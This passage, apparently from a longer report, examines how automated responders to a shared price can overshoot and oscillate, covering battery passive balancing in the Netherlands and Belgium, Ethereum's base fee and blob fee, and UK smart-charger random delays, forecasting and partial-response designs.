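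Lips and Lens calculated g and l from a simulation of the German grid, using both German and Dutch rules for the imbalance price. They varied how late in the quarter-hour the companies act and how fast their equipment is. The fast equipment reaches full power in 15 seconds, and the slow equipment obeys the 20% limit. These are the results under Dutch pricing:

| Minute in which they act | Equipment | Chance that each responds | Chance that both respond | Average chance that both respond after learning |
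|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | 36% | 13% | 14% |
| 1 | Slow | 44% | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | Fast | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | Slow | 53% | 28% | 18% |
| 10 | Fast | 59% | 35% | 19% |
| 10 | Slow | 71% | 50% | 23% |

The last column comes from simulations in which the companies play repeatedly and gradually favor whichever option has paid better, while still sometimes trying the other. Lips and Lens averaged the results over many different settings for how the companies learn.

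Acting later makes overshoot more likely in every comparison. With fast equipment under Dutch pricing, the loss from both responding falls by almost half between minute 1 and minute 10, while the gain from responding alone rises by more than 40%. This is probably because a late mistake costs money for less of the quarter-hour. Companies will tend to act later if the market data arrives later, so Lips and Lens call the longer publication delay counterproductive. They would rather give companies clear information about potential gains and losses as early in the quarter-hour as possible.

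Companies may also choose to wait. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) points out that batteries can hold back until the last minutes of a quarter-hour, when the price is easier to predict. The payment depends on energy over the whole quarter-hour, so a battery can wait and then run briefly at high power. To deliver 5 megawatt-hours, it can run at 20 megawatts for all fifteen minutes or at 100 megawatts for the last three. It earns the same either way, but waiting makes its power five times as high in those three minutes, and other batteries have the same reason to wait.

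The ramp limit looks better than the delay in the simulation. Slow equipment makes it a little more likely that both companies respond, because the loss from doing so is smaller. But it also makes the balance change more gradually, and Lips and Lens consider the overall effect on stability positive.

The one-in-two chance of overshoot depends on the companies choosing at random. When the learning companies always picked whichever option looked better, the average chance of overshoot was half a percent or less, because one nearly always responded while the other stayed out. Real companies differ in costs and equipment, which could also help them settle into separate roles. Lips and Lens suggest giving companies a way to communicate so that they could take turns.

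The model also leaves out the deterrent effect that TenneT hoped a delay would have. Both companies know exactly what they stand to gain or lose, so a delay can't deter them. The model therefore shows that later decisions are riskier for the grid when companies are equally sure of the payoffs, and the Dutch experience suggests that any deterrent effect was modest.

### When more batteries stop helping

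In Lips and Lens's game, companies lose money whenever they overshoot, which gives them some reason to hold back. *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (2026) finds that this restraint may be too weak in Belgium. Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues took the actual imbalance for each minute of 2023, added simulated batteries that respond to the published price, and recalculated which reserves the Belgian operator, Elia, would have had to activate. The new activations changed the price, which reached the batteries after a delay of about two minutes, and the batteries responded again.

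Each battery discharges at full power when the latest price is above an upper threshold and charges at full power when it is below a lower one. The batteries have limits on their stored energy and number of cycles, and take two hours to empty. Bruninx and colleagues divided them into three groups by level of risk, with thresholds that would have worked well at 2022 prices. The trading rules don't account for a battery's own effect on the price or for what the other batteries will do.

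Adding 200 megawatts of batteries made large imbalances rarer and cut Elia's balancing costs by about 12.5%. Beyond 200 megawatts, costs began to rise again, and from 450 megawatts they were higher than with no added batteries. Elia was paying for reserves to counteract the batteries, and the settlement payments didn't fully cover the expense. Tolstrup and colleagues give Belgium's peak demand as about 10 gigawatts, so 450 megawatts is less than 5% of it.

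The harm from adding batteries starts well before 450 megawatts. At 300 megawatts, the fleet as a whole still saves Elia money, but the last 100 megawatts have made balancing more expensive. An owner deciding whether to join sees none of this. Profit per megawatt fell steeply up to about 200 megawatts and then more slowly, and it was still positive when total costs had risen above their starting level. (This is profit before grid fees and without the price of the battery, so it shows that existing batteries would keep responding, not that people would keep buying new ones.)

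Once the fleet reached 100 megawatts, the cautious batteries earned more than the medium-risk group. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that the cautious batteries' stricter thresholds kept them out of situations where overshoot was most likely.

Part of the gap between private profit and system cost comes from the fifteen-minute settlement period. As the fleet grew, the minute-by-minute imbalance clearly got worse, but the fifteen-minute averages hardly changed because the swings canceled out. The grid has to absorb every swing as it happens, but battery owners are charged or paid based on the average. Two alternative price formulas that Elia was considering gave much the same overall pattern.

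The thresholds of 200 and 450 megawatts are less certain than the pattern. The 2023 data already includes the companies that were responding at the time, so the thresholds count only additional batteries. The simulation activates reserves once a minute, whereas Elia recalculates every four seconds, and it leaves out reserves from neighboring countries. Most importantly, the simulation assumes that batteries ignore their own effect on the price. This is reasonable for a small battery but not for a company with 100 megawatts, which would notice that it was moving the price against itself. Bruninx and colleagues therefore suggest that Elia encourage owners to use controllers that account for their effect on the market and for other companies' reactions.

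### Why the operators keep publishing

TenneT could end most or all of these responses by no longer publishing the data. The main evidence for what it would lose is Belgium's experience since 2012. According to Tolstrup and colleagues, Elia previously charged different prices to companies with a shortage and companies with a surplus, so a company earned little by deviating from its schedule in a way that reduced the imbalance. During large imbalances, companies that had been helping would return to their schedules and make the imbalance worse. Some imbalances lasted all day, and Elia often had to ask neighboring countries for emergency support.

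On 1 January 2012, Elia switched to a single price that rewards any deviation that helps balance the grid, and it published the state of the grid in real time. By the middle of that year, greenhouse owners with small heat-and-power plants had started to adjust their output to the price, though nobody had planned for this. They provided up to 200 megawatts of support. Large companies held back for fear of liability until Elia changed their contracts in 2013.

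Belgium has added about 14 gigawatts of renewable generation since 2009, more than its peak demand. Its imbalances nevertheless returned to their 2009 level and stayed there, and Elia hasn't had to contract more reserves. Tolstrup and two colleagues attribute part of this to passive balancing. They rely heavily on Elia's data, and one of them, Bob Hebb, presented the Belgian system on Elia's behalf in 2017.

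Germany formally forbids passive balancing. Its wind and solar capacity has grown sixfold since 2008, yet its grid operators have halved their reserves. Researchers mostly credit better forecasts, cooperation between the four operators, and a market in which companies can trade until five minutes before delivery. Some of these improvements could have helped Belgium too, so Belgium's results can't be credited to passive balancing alone. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Tolstrup and colleagues see strong signs that German companies balance passively anyway, since the imbalance price rewards them and a ban is hard to enforce.

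Withholding the data might reduce passive balancing without ending it, because large companies with good forecasting could still estimate which way the grid was out of balance. Small companies would have to guess or stop passive balancing. European rules also require grid operators to publish the current balance within 30 minutes.

The Dutch operators considered ending publication of the live imbalance price but rejected the idea. TenneT would have to buy more reserves to replace the voluntary help, and the country needs the same flexible equipment to relieve overloaded power lines and secure its supply. The operators also rejected accepting the oscillations, which could cause an emergency in an extreme case. Faster reserves would take a long time to introduce and wouldn't remove the oscillations completely.

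Elia, Belgium's grid operator, allows passive balancing only by companies with physical equipment, and these companies must be able to return to their schedules when Elia asks. If purely financial traders all made the same mistake, Elia could not correct it in real time. Elia also plans to publish price forecasts to guide the response and is considering ramp limits for batteries.

Publishing the data sooner might work better than publishing it later. At a meeting in February 2025, Energie-Nederland asked whether companies would restrain themselves if they could see the balance in real time, since they would notice at once when the shortage was gone. TenneT agreed in principle, but it feared that companies would use live data to deliberately push the grid out of balance when they could gain from it, so it had no plans to remove the delay altogether.

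## Ethereum's congestion fee as a price answered by software

The Dutch imbalance price reached batteries minutes late, and nobody knew the final payment until the quarter-hour was over. Ethereum, a public computer network that records payments and runs small programs, has a congestion price that changes every 12 seconds and that everyone knows before it applies. Wallet software and trading programs respond to it on their owners' behalf, yet use of the network can still swing between zero and the maximum within seconds.

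### Blocks, gas and the base fee

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers, called nodes, each keep a copy of. Users add to it by sending transactions, such as a payment or an instruction to a program on the blockchain. The network adds a batch of transactions, called a block, every 12 seconds, and every node has to carry out all the transactions in it. Gas is the unit for this work. *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) gives 21,000 units of gas as typical for a simple payment and 500,000 as an example for setting up a new program.

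Each transaction makes work for people who gain nothing from it. Berger, Felten and Fritsch (2026), in *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559*, describe two kinds of harm from overuse. Nodes with weaker hardware fall behind, so the people relying on them see old information and more of their transactions fail. Some transactions also add data that every node must keep, so months of heavy use fill every node's disk. For these reasons, each block has a hard limit on gas and a target of half that limit. Wu and Leonardos (2026), in *More Meters or More Prices?*, give the limit as 60 million gas and the target as 30 million in October 2026.

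Until August 2021, users bid for space in each block and had to guess how much to offer. An upgrade called EIP-1559 replaced the auction with a base fee per unit of gas, which is the same for everyone in a block. Each transaction carries a maximum fee and can go into a block only if the base fee is no higher than that. It pays the block's base fee even if its maximum is higher. Users add a small tip for the block's producer. The network destroys the base fee, so block producers can't profit by faking demand to push it up.

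A transaction with a maximum fee responds automatically to the current fee. The owner sets the maximum once, usually by accepting the wallet's suggestion, and the transaction then is included in a block or waits, depending on the fee.

After every block, the software updates the fee:

new fee = old fee × [1 + (1/8) × (use − target) / target]

A full block uses twice the target, so it raises the fee by an eighth, or 12.5%. An empty block lowers it by 12.5%. Suppose the fee starts at 20 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency):

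| Block | Fee in gwei | Gas used | Change in fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.00 | 60 million | +12.5% |
| 2 | 22.50 | 45 million | +6.25% |
| 3 | 23.91 | 0 | −12.5% |
| 4 | 20.92 | | |

The cap on each step makes the fee predictable. If a wallet sets its maximum at twice the current fee, that maximum will cover at least the next five increases, because five increases of 12.5% multiply the fee by only about 1.8.

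### When the fee settles

Suppose demand is steady and the fee is 1% above the level at which use would equal the target. If the elasticity of demand is E (ignoring the minus sign), use is about E% below the target, so the rule lowers the fee by E/8 percent. The deviation in the next block is therefore

1 − E/8

times the present one. With an elasticity of 4, it halves every block. Between 8 and 16, the fee lands on the other side of the balanced level each time, but the swings shrink. They grow only if E is above 16, which is where the loop gain passes 1.

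Demand can easily reach an elasticity of 16 when users are willing to pay nearly the same amount. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which each block has room for 1,000 transactions and a target of 500. For each block, 3,000 transactions arrive, with maximum fees spread evenly from 200 to 230. The balanced fee is 225, because exactly 500 transactions have a maximum at or above it. Raising the fee by 1%, or 2.25, prices out 225 of those 500, so the elasticity is 45 and each deviation from the balanced fee is about 4.6 times the last, in the opposite direction.

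If the fee is 226, only 400 transactions enter the block and the next fee is 220.4. At that fee, 965 enter and the fee rises to 246, which is more than anyone will pay. The next block is empty, the one after it is full, and nearly every later block is either empty or full. If the maximum fees were spread from 100 to 400 instead, the balanced fee would be 350, the elasticity would be 7, and each deviation from the balanced fee would be an eighth of the previous one.

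Copies of one trading program pursuing the same profit would have nearly the same maximum fee, so automation naturally produces this kind of crowding. Heavy demand makes it worse because it raises the balanced fee towards the highest maximum, where a small increase prices out a larger share of the remaining users.

Leonardos and colleagues prove that the fee can also become chaotic in the mathematical sense. It then has cycles of every length, and two almost equal starting fees can follow paths that repeatedly separate and come back together, which makes prediction impossible in practice. With maximum fees between 200 and 220, demand for two full blocks' worth of space per block didn't meet their test for chaos, but demand for five did. For any step size, they can construct a set of users that makes the fee chaotic.

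They also show that, with a step of an eighth, the fee settles from any starting point if just enough transactions arrive to fill each block, their maximum fees are evenly spread, and the gap between the highest and lowest of those fees is at least about 14% of the middle one.

Even when the fee moves chaotically, it stays within 12.5% of its balanced level once it has come close, because the rule always moves it towards that level and can overshoot by at most one step. The amount of block space used is not limited in this way, since a fee a few percent too high can leave a block empty.

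Transactions waiting for a lower fee form a backlog, much like demand postponed during expensive hours on a power grid. When the fee falls far enough, many of them become eligible at once. In simulations by Leonardos and colleagues, blocks almost never swung between full and empty if nodes discarded every transaction whose maximum fee was below the current fee. Keeping those within a third of the current fee brought back about as many swings as keeping everything. But discarding all transactions below the current fee left users with less benefit and block producers with lower earnings.

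### What real blocks showed

Reijsbergen and colleagues studied Ethereum's blocks from August 2021, when the rule took effect. In a calm stretch of 450 blocks, the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei while blocks swung between empty and full. Over the whole period, about a quarter of blocks were more than 95% full.

They attribute the swings to the fixed step, as the theory predicts. Some of the variation may have had a simpler cause, the random timing of blocks. At that time, the intervals between blocks averaged about 13 seconds, and more transactions were waiting to be included after a long gap.

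Average use, however, was close to the target. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues prove in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (2022) that it must end up between the target and 6.27% above it, even when the fee is chaotic. The excess arises because a full block raises the fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%, so one of each leaves the fee 1.6% lower (1.125 × 0.875 = 0.984). Keeping the fee steady therefore takes about 17 full blocks for every 15 empty ones, which puts average use about 6% above the target.

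Real blocks averaged 2.9% above the target at first. The excess fell to 2.0% after Ethereum changed how it produces blocks in 2022, which made them arrive at regular intervals. Leonardos and colleagues suggest that the regular timing may be one reason for the drop. If so, random gaps between blocks may have caused part of the earlier variation.

How much the swings matter depends on which harm the target is meant to prevent. Disks fill up at the same rate whether blocks are all half full or alternately full and empty. But a slow node has to process each full block before the next one arrives, even when the average block size is on target.

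### Small elasticities and large swings

Measured elasticities are far below 16. Wu and Leonardos compared activity in the five weeks before and after two increases in the gas limit in 2025, which lowered fees, and estimated elasticities of 0.12 for computation, 0.23 for data sent with transactions and 0.34 for adding permanent data. Anchuri and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2*, followed 44,457 busy wallets through 2025 and found that a 10% higher fee cut gas use by 0.06%. They held the number of transactions fixed, so their figure covers only gas used per transaction.

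Neither result rules out instability, because stability depends on whether a transaction goes into this block or a later one. If a thousand transactions wait two blocks for a lower fee, total use over five weeks stays the same, but one block may be empty and another full. Electric cars are similar, since the price has a much larger effect on when they charge than on how much.

Automated senders don't always respond strongly to the fee. The most persistently active group, about 9% of the wallets that Anchuri and Mamageishvili studied, typically sent transactions in 38% of the year's hours and showed no significant response to the fee. Some programs have to post data at regular intervals, whatever the fee. The most responsive wallets included one group that mostly avoided expensive hours and another that was especially active in them.

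### Choosing the step size

A smaller step would calm the swings but make the fee slower to follow a real change in demand. On 14 August 2021, during a sale of digital collectibles, the average price that users offered rose from 41 gwei to 1,360 within two blocks. The base fee needs about 20 full blocks to rise tenfold, which took more than four minutes. *Optimal Dynamic Fees for Blockchain Resources* (Crapis, Moallemi and Wang, 2023) treats this as a general trade-off between following lasting shifts in demand and ignoring block-to-block noise.

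Reijsbergen and colleagues proposed a step that varies with how full recent blocks are. If the last eight blocks were on average less than a quarter full or more than three-quarters full, the step grows by 0.025. Otherwise it shrinks by 5%, down to a minimum of 0.0125. In their simulations, this cut the share of nearly full blocks from 23% to 5% and still let the fee rise quickly when demand surged. Ethereum has kept the fixed step of an eighth.

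### More room and separate prices

Since then, the main changes have been to the amount of block space and what the fee covers. Ethereum raised the gas limit from 30 million to 60 million in three steps during 2025. Between February and May 2026, the typical base fee was about 0.11 gwei, less than 0.5% of its level in that calm stretch of August 2021.

More space makes it harder for one fee to manage several resources. In an example from Wu and Leonardos, demand for permanent storage reaches its target at a fee of 1, while demand for computation would need a fee of 1/16 to reach its target. A shared fee settles at 1, which leaves half of the computation target unused.

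Glamsterdam, an upgrade still to come in October 2026, is designed to raise the limit to 200 million and count new permanent data separately. It keeps a single fee, which adjusts to whichever count is higher. Another proposal, EIP-7999, would give computation, data and permanent storage their own fees. In simulations by Wu and Leonardos, separate fees allowed 4% to 34% more computation with similarly little congestion. Wu and Leonardos assumed that demand for each resource depends only on its own price, because past data can't show how users would switch between resources.

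Robinhood Chain, a separate blockchain, uses two targets instead. According to Berger and colleagues, a low target with gradual price changes limits the growth of stored data, while a high target with fast changes protects the nodes from overload.

### The blob fee

One resource, space for rollup data, already has its own price. Rollups are networks that process transactions more cheaply and record compressed data about them on Ethereum. They used to put this data in ordinary transactions and pay for it in gas. Since March 2024 they have been able to buy blobs instead, which are 128-kibibyte packets that nodes keep for only about 18 days.

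The blob fee depends on a running total of how far use has exceeded its target. Each blob above the target raises the fee by a fixed percentage, and each blob below it undoes one such increase. A full block followed by one equally far below the target therefore returns the fee to exactly where it started, which doesn't happen under the base-fee rule. Leonardos and colleagues prove that an exponential rule of this kind brings average use exactly to the target. This works only while the fee is above its minimum, because at the minimum it can't fall further to attract more use.

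The blob fee originally had a minimum of one wei, a billionth of a gwei, per unit of blob space. *The Early Days of the Ethereum Blob Fee Market and Lessons Learnt* (2025) describes a surge in demand during which the fee rose by about 15 orders of magnitude in six hours. The rise took that long because the rule takes more than ten blocks to raise the fee tenfold.

Ghasemlu (2026), in *Demand Under a Mechanical Price*, followed the market through all its changes up to September 2026:

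| Rules from | Target and maximum blobs per block | Use as a share of target | Blocks with the fee at one wei |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 3 and 6 | 84% | 25% |
| 7 May 2025 | 6 and 9 | 76% | 49% |
| 3 December 2025 | 6 and 9 | 85% | 0% |
| 9 December 2025 | 10 and 15 | 47% | 0% |
| 7 January 2026 | 14 and 21 | 30% | 0% |

Rollups had used nearly all of the blob target for months before Ethereum raised it in May 2025. The fee then fell from about $1.40 per blob to almost nothing within a day, but purchases rose by only 24%. Ghasemlu estimates the elasticity at about 0.19 and considers this more likely too high than too low, because a rise in the price of ether probably increased activity at the same time.

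The December 2025 upgrade added a reserve price of roughly a sixteenth of the ordinary base fee, so the fee no longer has to climb from one wei when demand surges. Since January 2026, this reserve price has set the fee in 87% of blocks. Use is at 30% of the target, so there is little congestion for the fee to manage.

### Where the fee differs from a charge for harm

A side-effect charge is based on the harm, so the dye works would still pay $50 a batch if dyed cloth became twice as valuable. Ethereum's fee instead adjusts to keep use near a target. If transactions become twice as valuable to users, the fee rises until use returns to the target, even though each unit of gas creates no more work for the nodes than before. Ghasemlu makes the same point about blobs, whose fee adjusts by a fixed rule to move use towards a target quantity.

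The harm that gas use does to others affects the fee only through the choice of target. The fee equals that harm only if the target is set where one more unit of gas would benefit its user exactly as much as it would harm everyone else. The update rule can't determine that point, so anyone who used the rule to price other side effects, such as those of AI agents, would have to work out the right target separately.

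Berger and colleagues use the fee as a deterrent, choosing settings that would make it prohibitively expensive to exceed a safe level of use for a month. Their example budgets, roughly $10 million to $1 billion, reflect what an attacker might be able to spend, not the damage an attack would cause.

Ethereum also limits each block to twice its target size, so if many programs respond to a low fee at once, the excess transactions wait. Most physical systems lack this safeguard. For example, a neighbourhood transformer has to carry whatever the charging cars draw until a fuse blows.

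## Changing how responders act: random delays, partial responses and forecasts

A transformer can't limit how many cars draw power from it, but manufacturers can program chargers to limit the load on their own. The chargers can start at scattered times, charge more slowly, respond to only some price changes, or adjust for what other devices are about to do.

### A random wait of up to ten minutes

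The UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require private chargers in Britain to add a random delay of up to 600 seconds by default whenever they are about to start charging or change their charging rate. The charger picks a new delay each time, to the nearest second. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, in case the default proves too short. The owner can cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply while the charger is providing a grid service that needs an immediate response.

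If 1,000 cars that each draw 7 kilowatts all start charging at midnight, the load jumps by 7 megawatts at once. With the random delay, about 100 cars start each minute, so the load climbs by 0.7 megawatts a minute and power stations have time to raise their output. A million such cars without the delay would add 7 gigawatts in a second, more than four times the surge after the England–Germany match.

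By ten past midnight, however, all 1,000 cars are charging. Each needs three hours, so the load stays at 7 megawatts until 3 a.m. The maximum delay of 30 minutes would make the load rise more slowly but wouldn't lower the peak. The rule therefore helps the operator who balances supply and demand but does almost nothing for the local transformer.

Even a much longer random delay may not lower the peak. If each car starts at a random time between midnight and 3 a.m., the load rises steadily and still reaches 7 megawatts at 3 a.m., when every car has started and none has finished. If each car instead tossed a coin to start at either midnight or 3 a.m., the load would stay near 3.5 megawatts. Shorter charges are easier to spread out, and cars that need only one hour and start at random between midnight and 5 a.m. produce a peak of about 1.4 megawatts.

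Computer programs use random waits with more success. When a busy server rejects requests from 1,000 programs, each program waits for a random time before trying again, so they don't all return together. If a request takes a hundredth of a second and the programs spread their retries over a minute, the server rarely handles two at once. Nardelli and Kühnlenz compare random delays in appliances to Aloha, a protocol that lets radio stations share a channel in a similar way. The method works well for computers because the jobs are much shorter than the waits, whereas a car charges for many times longer than ten minutes.

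A half-hourly meter would barely show the British delay, because a car that starts charging five minutes late still uses five-sixths of the usual energy in its first half-hour. More than two years after the smart-charging rules took effect, Rowland found a spike at 00:30 in homes with electric cars, although some of those homes probably had older chargers. In *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?*, the Energy Networks Association, the trade body for Britain's network companies, expects Britain to need another method as charging demand grows.

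The delay costs owners little. It also postpones the charger's scheduled stop, so a car that isn't full when the cheap period ends may draw up to 1.2 kilowatt-hours at the higher price.

### Charging slowly through the cheap hours

The 1,000 cars could all charge at half power for the whole six-hour cheap period. The load would be 3.5 megawatts from midnight to 6 a.m., and every owner would pay the same as before. Identical chargers could do this without random numbers or any contact with one another. But each charger would need its owner's planned departure time, and an owner who unexpectedly had to leave at 3 a.m. would find the battery only half charged.

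Lavin and Hale (2026), in *How Improved Forecasting Can Increase the Bulk Power System Value*, tested a version of this at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory. They simulated New England's power system in 2038 with 5.3 million electric cars, 45% of the region's cars and other light vehicles. Each car had a week of trips to make and charged as cheaply as those trips allowed. Some runs used a time-of-use tariff that was cheap from midnight until 7 a.m. on weekdays and 9 a.m. at weekends. Others used hourly prices. Both sets of prices came from a simulation in which cars charged as soon as they parked, so the prices didn't react when the cars shifted their charging to other hours.

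To flatten the load, Lavin and Hale added an imaginary cost to the charging calculation of $1 for every megawatt by which the load changed from one hour to the next. Suppose a car needs 8 kilowatt-hours and has four equally cheap hours to charge in. Charging at 8 kilowatts for one hour has an imaginary cost of 1.6 cents, while charging at 2 kilowatts for all four costs 0.4 cents. This difference decides the schedule when hours have the same price, so the cars on the time-of-use tariff spread out their charging. The imaginary cost had less effect on cars charged hourly prices, because those prices often differed by more than the imaginary cost.

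Lavin and Hale applied the cost to the combined load of up to 100 cars, but they think individual chargers could do something similar if given each car's departure time and the charge it needed. When all the electric cars were on the time-of-use tariff and planned each charging session separately, their load peaked at 3.7 gigawatts. The peak was 4.0 gigawatts when they charged as soon as they parked, and 11.2 gigawatts on hourly prices.

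### Forecasting the response

Lavin and Hale also varied what the grid operator knew. Many power stations take hours to start, so the operator chooses a day ahead which ones to use. In the runs without a forecast, the operator expected the cars to charge as soon as they parked. In the runs with a perfect forecast, it knew exactly when they would charge.

The table gives the yearly saving in generation costs per participating car, compared with charging on arrival. Under direct control, a company schedules charging for thousands of cars in coordination with the power stations. Lavin and Hale counted only half of those cars' flexibility, because the combined total doesn't show which cars can charge at a given moment.

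| Share of all cars taking part | Flattened time-of-use, no forecast | Flattened time-of-use, perfect forecast | Hourly price, no forecast | Hourly price, perfect forecast | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $46 | $59 | $60 | $65 | $50 |
| 14% | $12 | $31 | $10 | $41 | $35 |
| 27% | −$12 | $27 | −$45 | $32 | $29 |
| 45% | −$68 | $20 | −$267 | $17 | $23 |

Without a forecast, even flattened charging made electricity more expensive to generate once 27% of cars took part. A perfect forecast turned these losses into savings without changing when cars charged, because the operator had cheaper power stations running to meet the demand and relied less on the expensive ones that start quickly.

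The forecast mattered even more when cars could move charging between days. With 27% of cars on hourly prices, it turned a loss of $1,025 per car into a saving of $27. Total load still rose by as much as 13.4 gigawatts in an hour, compared with 3.9 when cars charged on arrival, so the system still needed a lot of flexible generation. With 45% of cars on hourly prices, there was a loss of $34 per car even with a perfect forecast, while direct control saved $35.

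No forecast is perfect, but the response to a time-of-use tariff should be fairly easy to predict because the prices stay the same for years. Lavin and Hale say good day-ahead forecasts of total demand are typically wrong by 2–4%. They expect real results to be closer to the perfect-forecast case if forecasts of car charging become as accurate.

Direct control has to save enough to cover the cost of its extra equipment and software. In the table, at 45% participation, it saves only $3 more per car than the flattened tariff with a perfect forecast. Lavin and Hale cite a Baltimore program similar to direct control that expects to spend about $50 a year on each additional car, before any payments to customers.

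The study leaves out the cost of local networks, where a forecast can't help an overloaded transformer. Every time-of-use run also used flattening, so the study can't show how much of the saving came from it. The case for spreading out charging is therefore strong, but the dollar figures mostly measure the value of the forecast.

### Letting only some devices respond

Responders can also avoid overshoot if only some of them reconsider their use each time the price changes.

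In the simple market with a loop gain of be, each deviation from balance is −be times the previous one. Now let k be the share of customers who reconsider in each period, chosen at random, while the others carry on as before. A deviation of x then becomes

(1 − k)x + k(−be × x) = [1 − k(1 + be)]x

With a loop gain of 1.2, the swings grow if every customer responds to each price. Suppose the balanced level is 45.5 units and current use is 50. At the resulting price, total use would fall to 40 if every customer responded. If only 45% respond, total use is 0.55 × 50 + 0.45 × 40 = 45.5, so the market reaches balance almost exactly in one step.

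| Share that reconsiders, k | Multiplier | Periods until at most a tenth of the deviation is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.7 | −0.54 | 4 |
| 0.9 | −0.98 | 114 |
| 1 | −1.2 | Never |

Swings die out if the share k is below 2/(1 + be), where be is the loop gain, and the best share is half that limit. Nobody knows the loop gain exactly, but there is some room for error, since a share of 0.45 keeps the market stable up to a loop gain of about 3.4.

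Partial responses also slow the reaction to real shortages. If the price changes every five minutes and only a tenth of customers reconsider each time, removing 90% of the deviation in this market takes 50 minutes. After a power station failure, reserves would have to cover the gap in the meantime. In a market that was already stable, partial responses may only cause delay. With a loop gain of 0.1, a full response removes 90% of a deviation in one period, but a one-tenth response takes 20 periods.

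The best share is smaller when prices are older. In this example, it falls from about 0.45 to 0.15 if the price is one period older. A share of 0.45 would still be stable, but use would swing before settling at the balanced level.

Nardelli and Kühnlenz simulated something similar with appliances that monitored the voltage of a simple shared circuit. After a sudden drop, the appliances all postponed their next run, which pushed the voltage too high. They then switched on together and caused a deeper drop than the first. The swings continued after the original fault ended. The voltage settled when each appliance acted only with a certain probability or after a random wait, as long as the settings suited the circuit.

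### Checking the voltage first

A device can also use voltage to check whether a low price is misleading. The voltage on a local line falls as its load rises, so an appliance may be able to detect congestion on its street that the national price doesn't reflect.

Nardelli and Kühnlenz tested this with simulated washing machines that waited for low prices. As in the model by Krause and colleagues, many started at once when the price fell, which caused voltage drops. The drops were much smaller when each machine also checked the local voltage before starting.

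The machines shouldn't all check the voltage in the same second, because each would see the healthy level from before any of them started. A random wait before the check would let later machines detect the voltage drop caused by the earlier ones. The check could also be unfair, since homes at the far end of a line usually have lower voltage than those near the transformer and would have to wait more often. The simulation used a simple direct-current circuit, so it demonstrates the idea but can't show how well the check would work on a real street.

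### Allowing for everyone else

Nardelli and Kühnlenz argue that engineers designing a device should assume that others like it are on the same grid. A simple example shows why allowing for a device's own effect isn't enough.

Suppose a grid is 200 megawatts short and battery owners earn a profit per unit proportional to the shortage that remains. An owner who supplies x megawatts alone earns an amount proportional to x(200 − x), which is highest when x is 100. If four owners each make this calculation and ignore the others, they supply 400 megawatts in total, twice what the grid needs.

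If each of the four owners correctly expects the other three to supply 120 megawatts between them, each does best by supplying 40, and the total is 160. With n owners, each supplies 200/(n + 1) megawatts. The total gets closer to 200 as n grows but never exceeds it, so the grid doesn't overshoot.

Part of the shortage remains because the owners hold back to keep the price up. With only one owner, half the shortage remains. This is ordinary market power, so a controller that considers its own effect on the price can improve stability but raise customers' bills.

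The owners also need to know how many others will respond. If there are eight owners and each believes there are four, they supply 320 megawatts. A manufacturer knows how many of its own batteries it has sold but can only estimate its competitors' sales. If its estimate is wrong, every copy of its software makes the same mistake.

### Who has to require restraint

Owners have a good reason to anticipate others' responses, because they lose money if they sell into a surplus. Under most of the other methods, owners would have to give something up for the benefit of the grid.

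Suppose power costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour at 2 a.m. and 9 cents at 3 a.m., and chargers due to start at 2 a.m. are supposed to switch to 3 a.m. 45% of the time. For a car that needs 7 kilowatt-hours, staying at 2 a.m. costs 21 cents more. An owner who reprograms the charger to switch every time saves about 12 cents a night on average. One such charger makes no noticeable difference to the grid, but if every owner does it, the oscillation returns. An owner whose charger skips the voltage check benefits similarly, because it starts while neighbouring chargers wait.

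Manufacturers that compete on savings or convenience therefore have little reason to include these safeguards. Some Dutch companies refused a voluntary ramp limit because their competitors might ignore it. A regulator can remove this disadvantage by imposing the same rule on every manufacturer.

Owners have the right to cancel the British delay, and officials report in a consultation for the UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) that some companies took this as permission to offer a permanent off switch. The draft of the UK government's *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* (2026) would make a cancelled delay return the next time the device is used, and would extend the delay to home batteries and most electric heating systems from 31 December 2027. BEAMA (2026), a manufacturers' trade association, objected that the regulations as a whole couldn't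 work in their current form.

The draft also requires chargers to come with default charging hours outside 8–11 a.m. and 4–10 p.m. on weekdays. If many manufacturers choose 10 p.m. as the default start, the regulations could themselves cause many chargers to start at once, and the random delay would only reduce the surge in demand.

A one-time override also doesn't help if everyone uses it on the same night. NESO's *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging* lists the risks of "greedy" charging, when people override their smart controls after a power cut, and "panic" charging before bad weather. The Energy Networks Association also warns about simultaneous overrides. The government's consultation proposes initially voluntary recommendations for how appliances should behave after power and communications failures.

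Device rules also leave a gap when a company controls thousands of appliances remotely. The random delay is off while a company directly controls an appliance to provide a grid service, so the company has to avoid switching all its appliances at once. In August 2026, the UK government decided that companies controlling household appliances will need a licence from March 2028, subject to Parliament's approval. But it plans to exempt control that benefits the customer and isn't a service to network operators or electricity traders. Depending on the final wording, this could exempt a company that only moves its customers' charging into the cheapest hours, even though that can cause herding.

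Network operators could also pay charging companies to limit demand. Samende and colleagues propose giving a company a changing allowance of local network capacity. The operator would reward the company for keeping demand between 40% and 70% of the allowance and for spreading charging more evenly. The operator could withhold part of the payment if the company exceeded its allowance when the network was congested. This would give the company a financial reason to stagger its customers' charging.

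## Changing the price: staggered, rate-dependent and smoothed tariffs

Under an ordinary tariff, an owner gains nothing by delaying or slowing charging to help the grid. Suppliers and grid operators can give owners a reason to do so by changing the price.

### Different cheap hours for different customers

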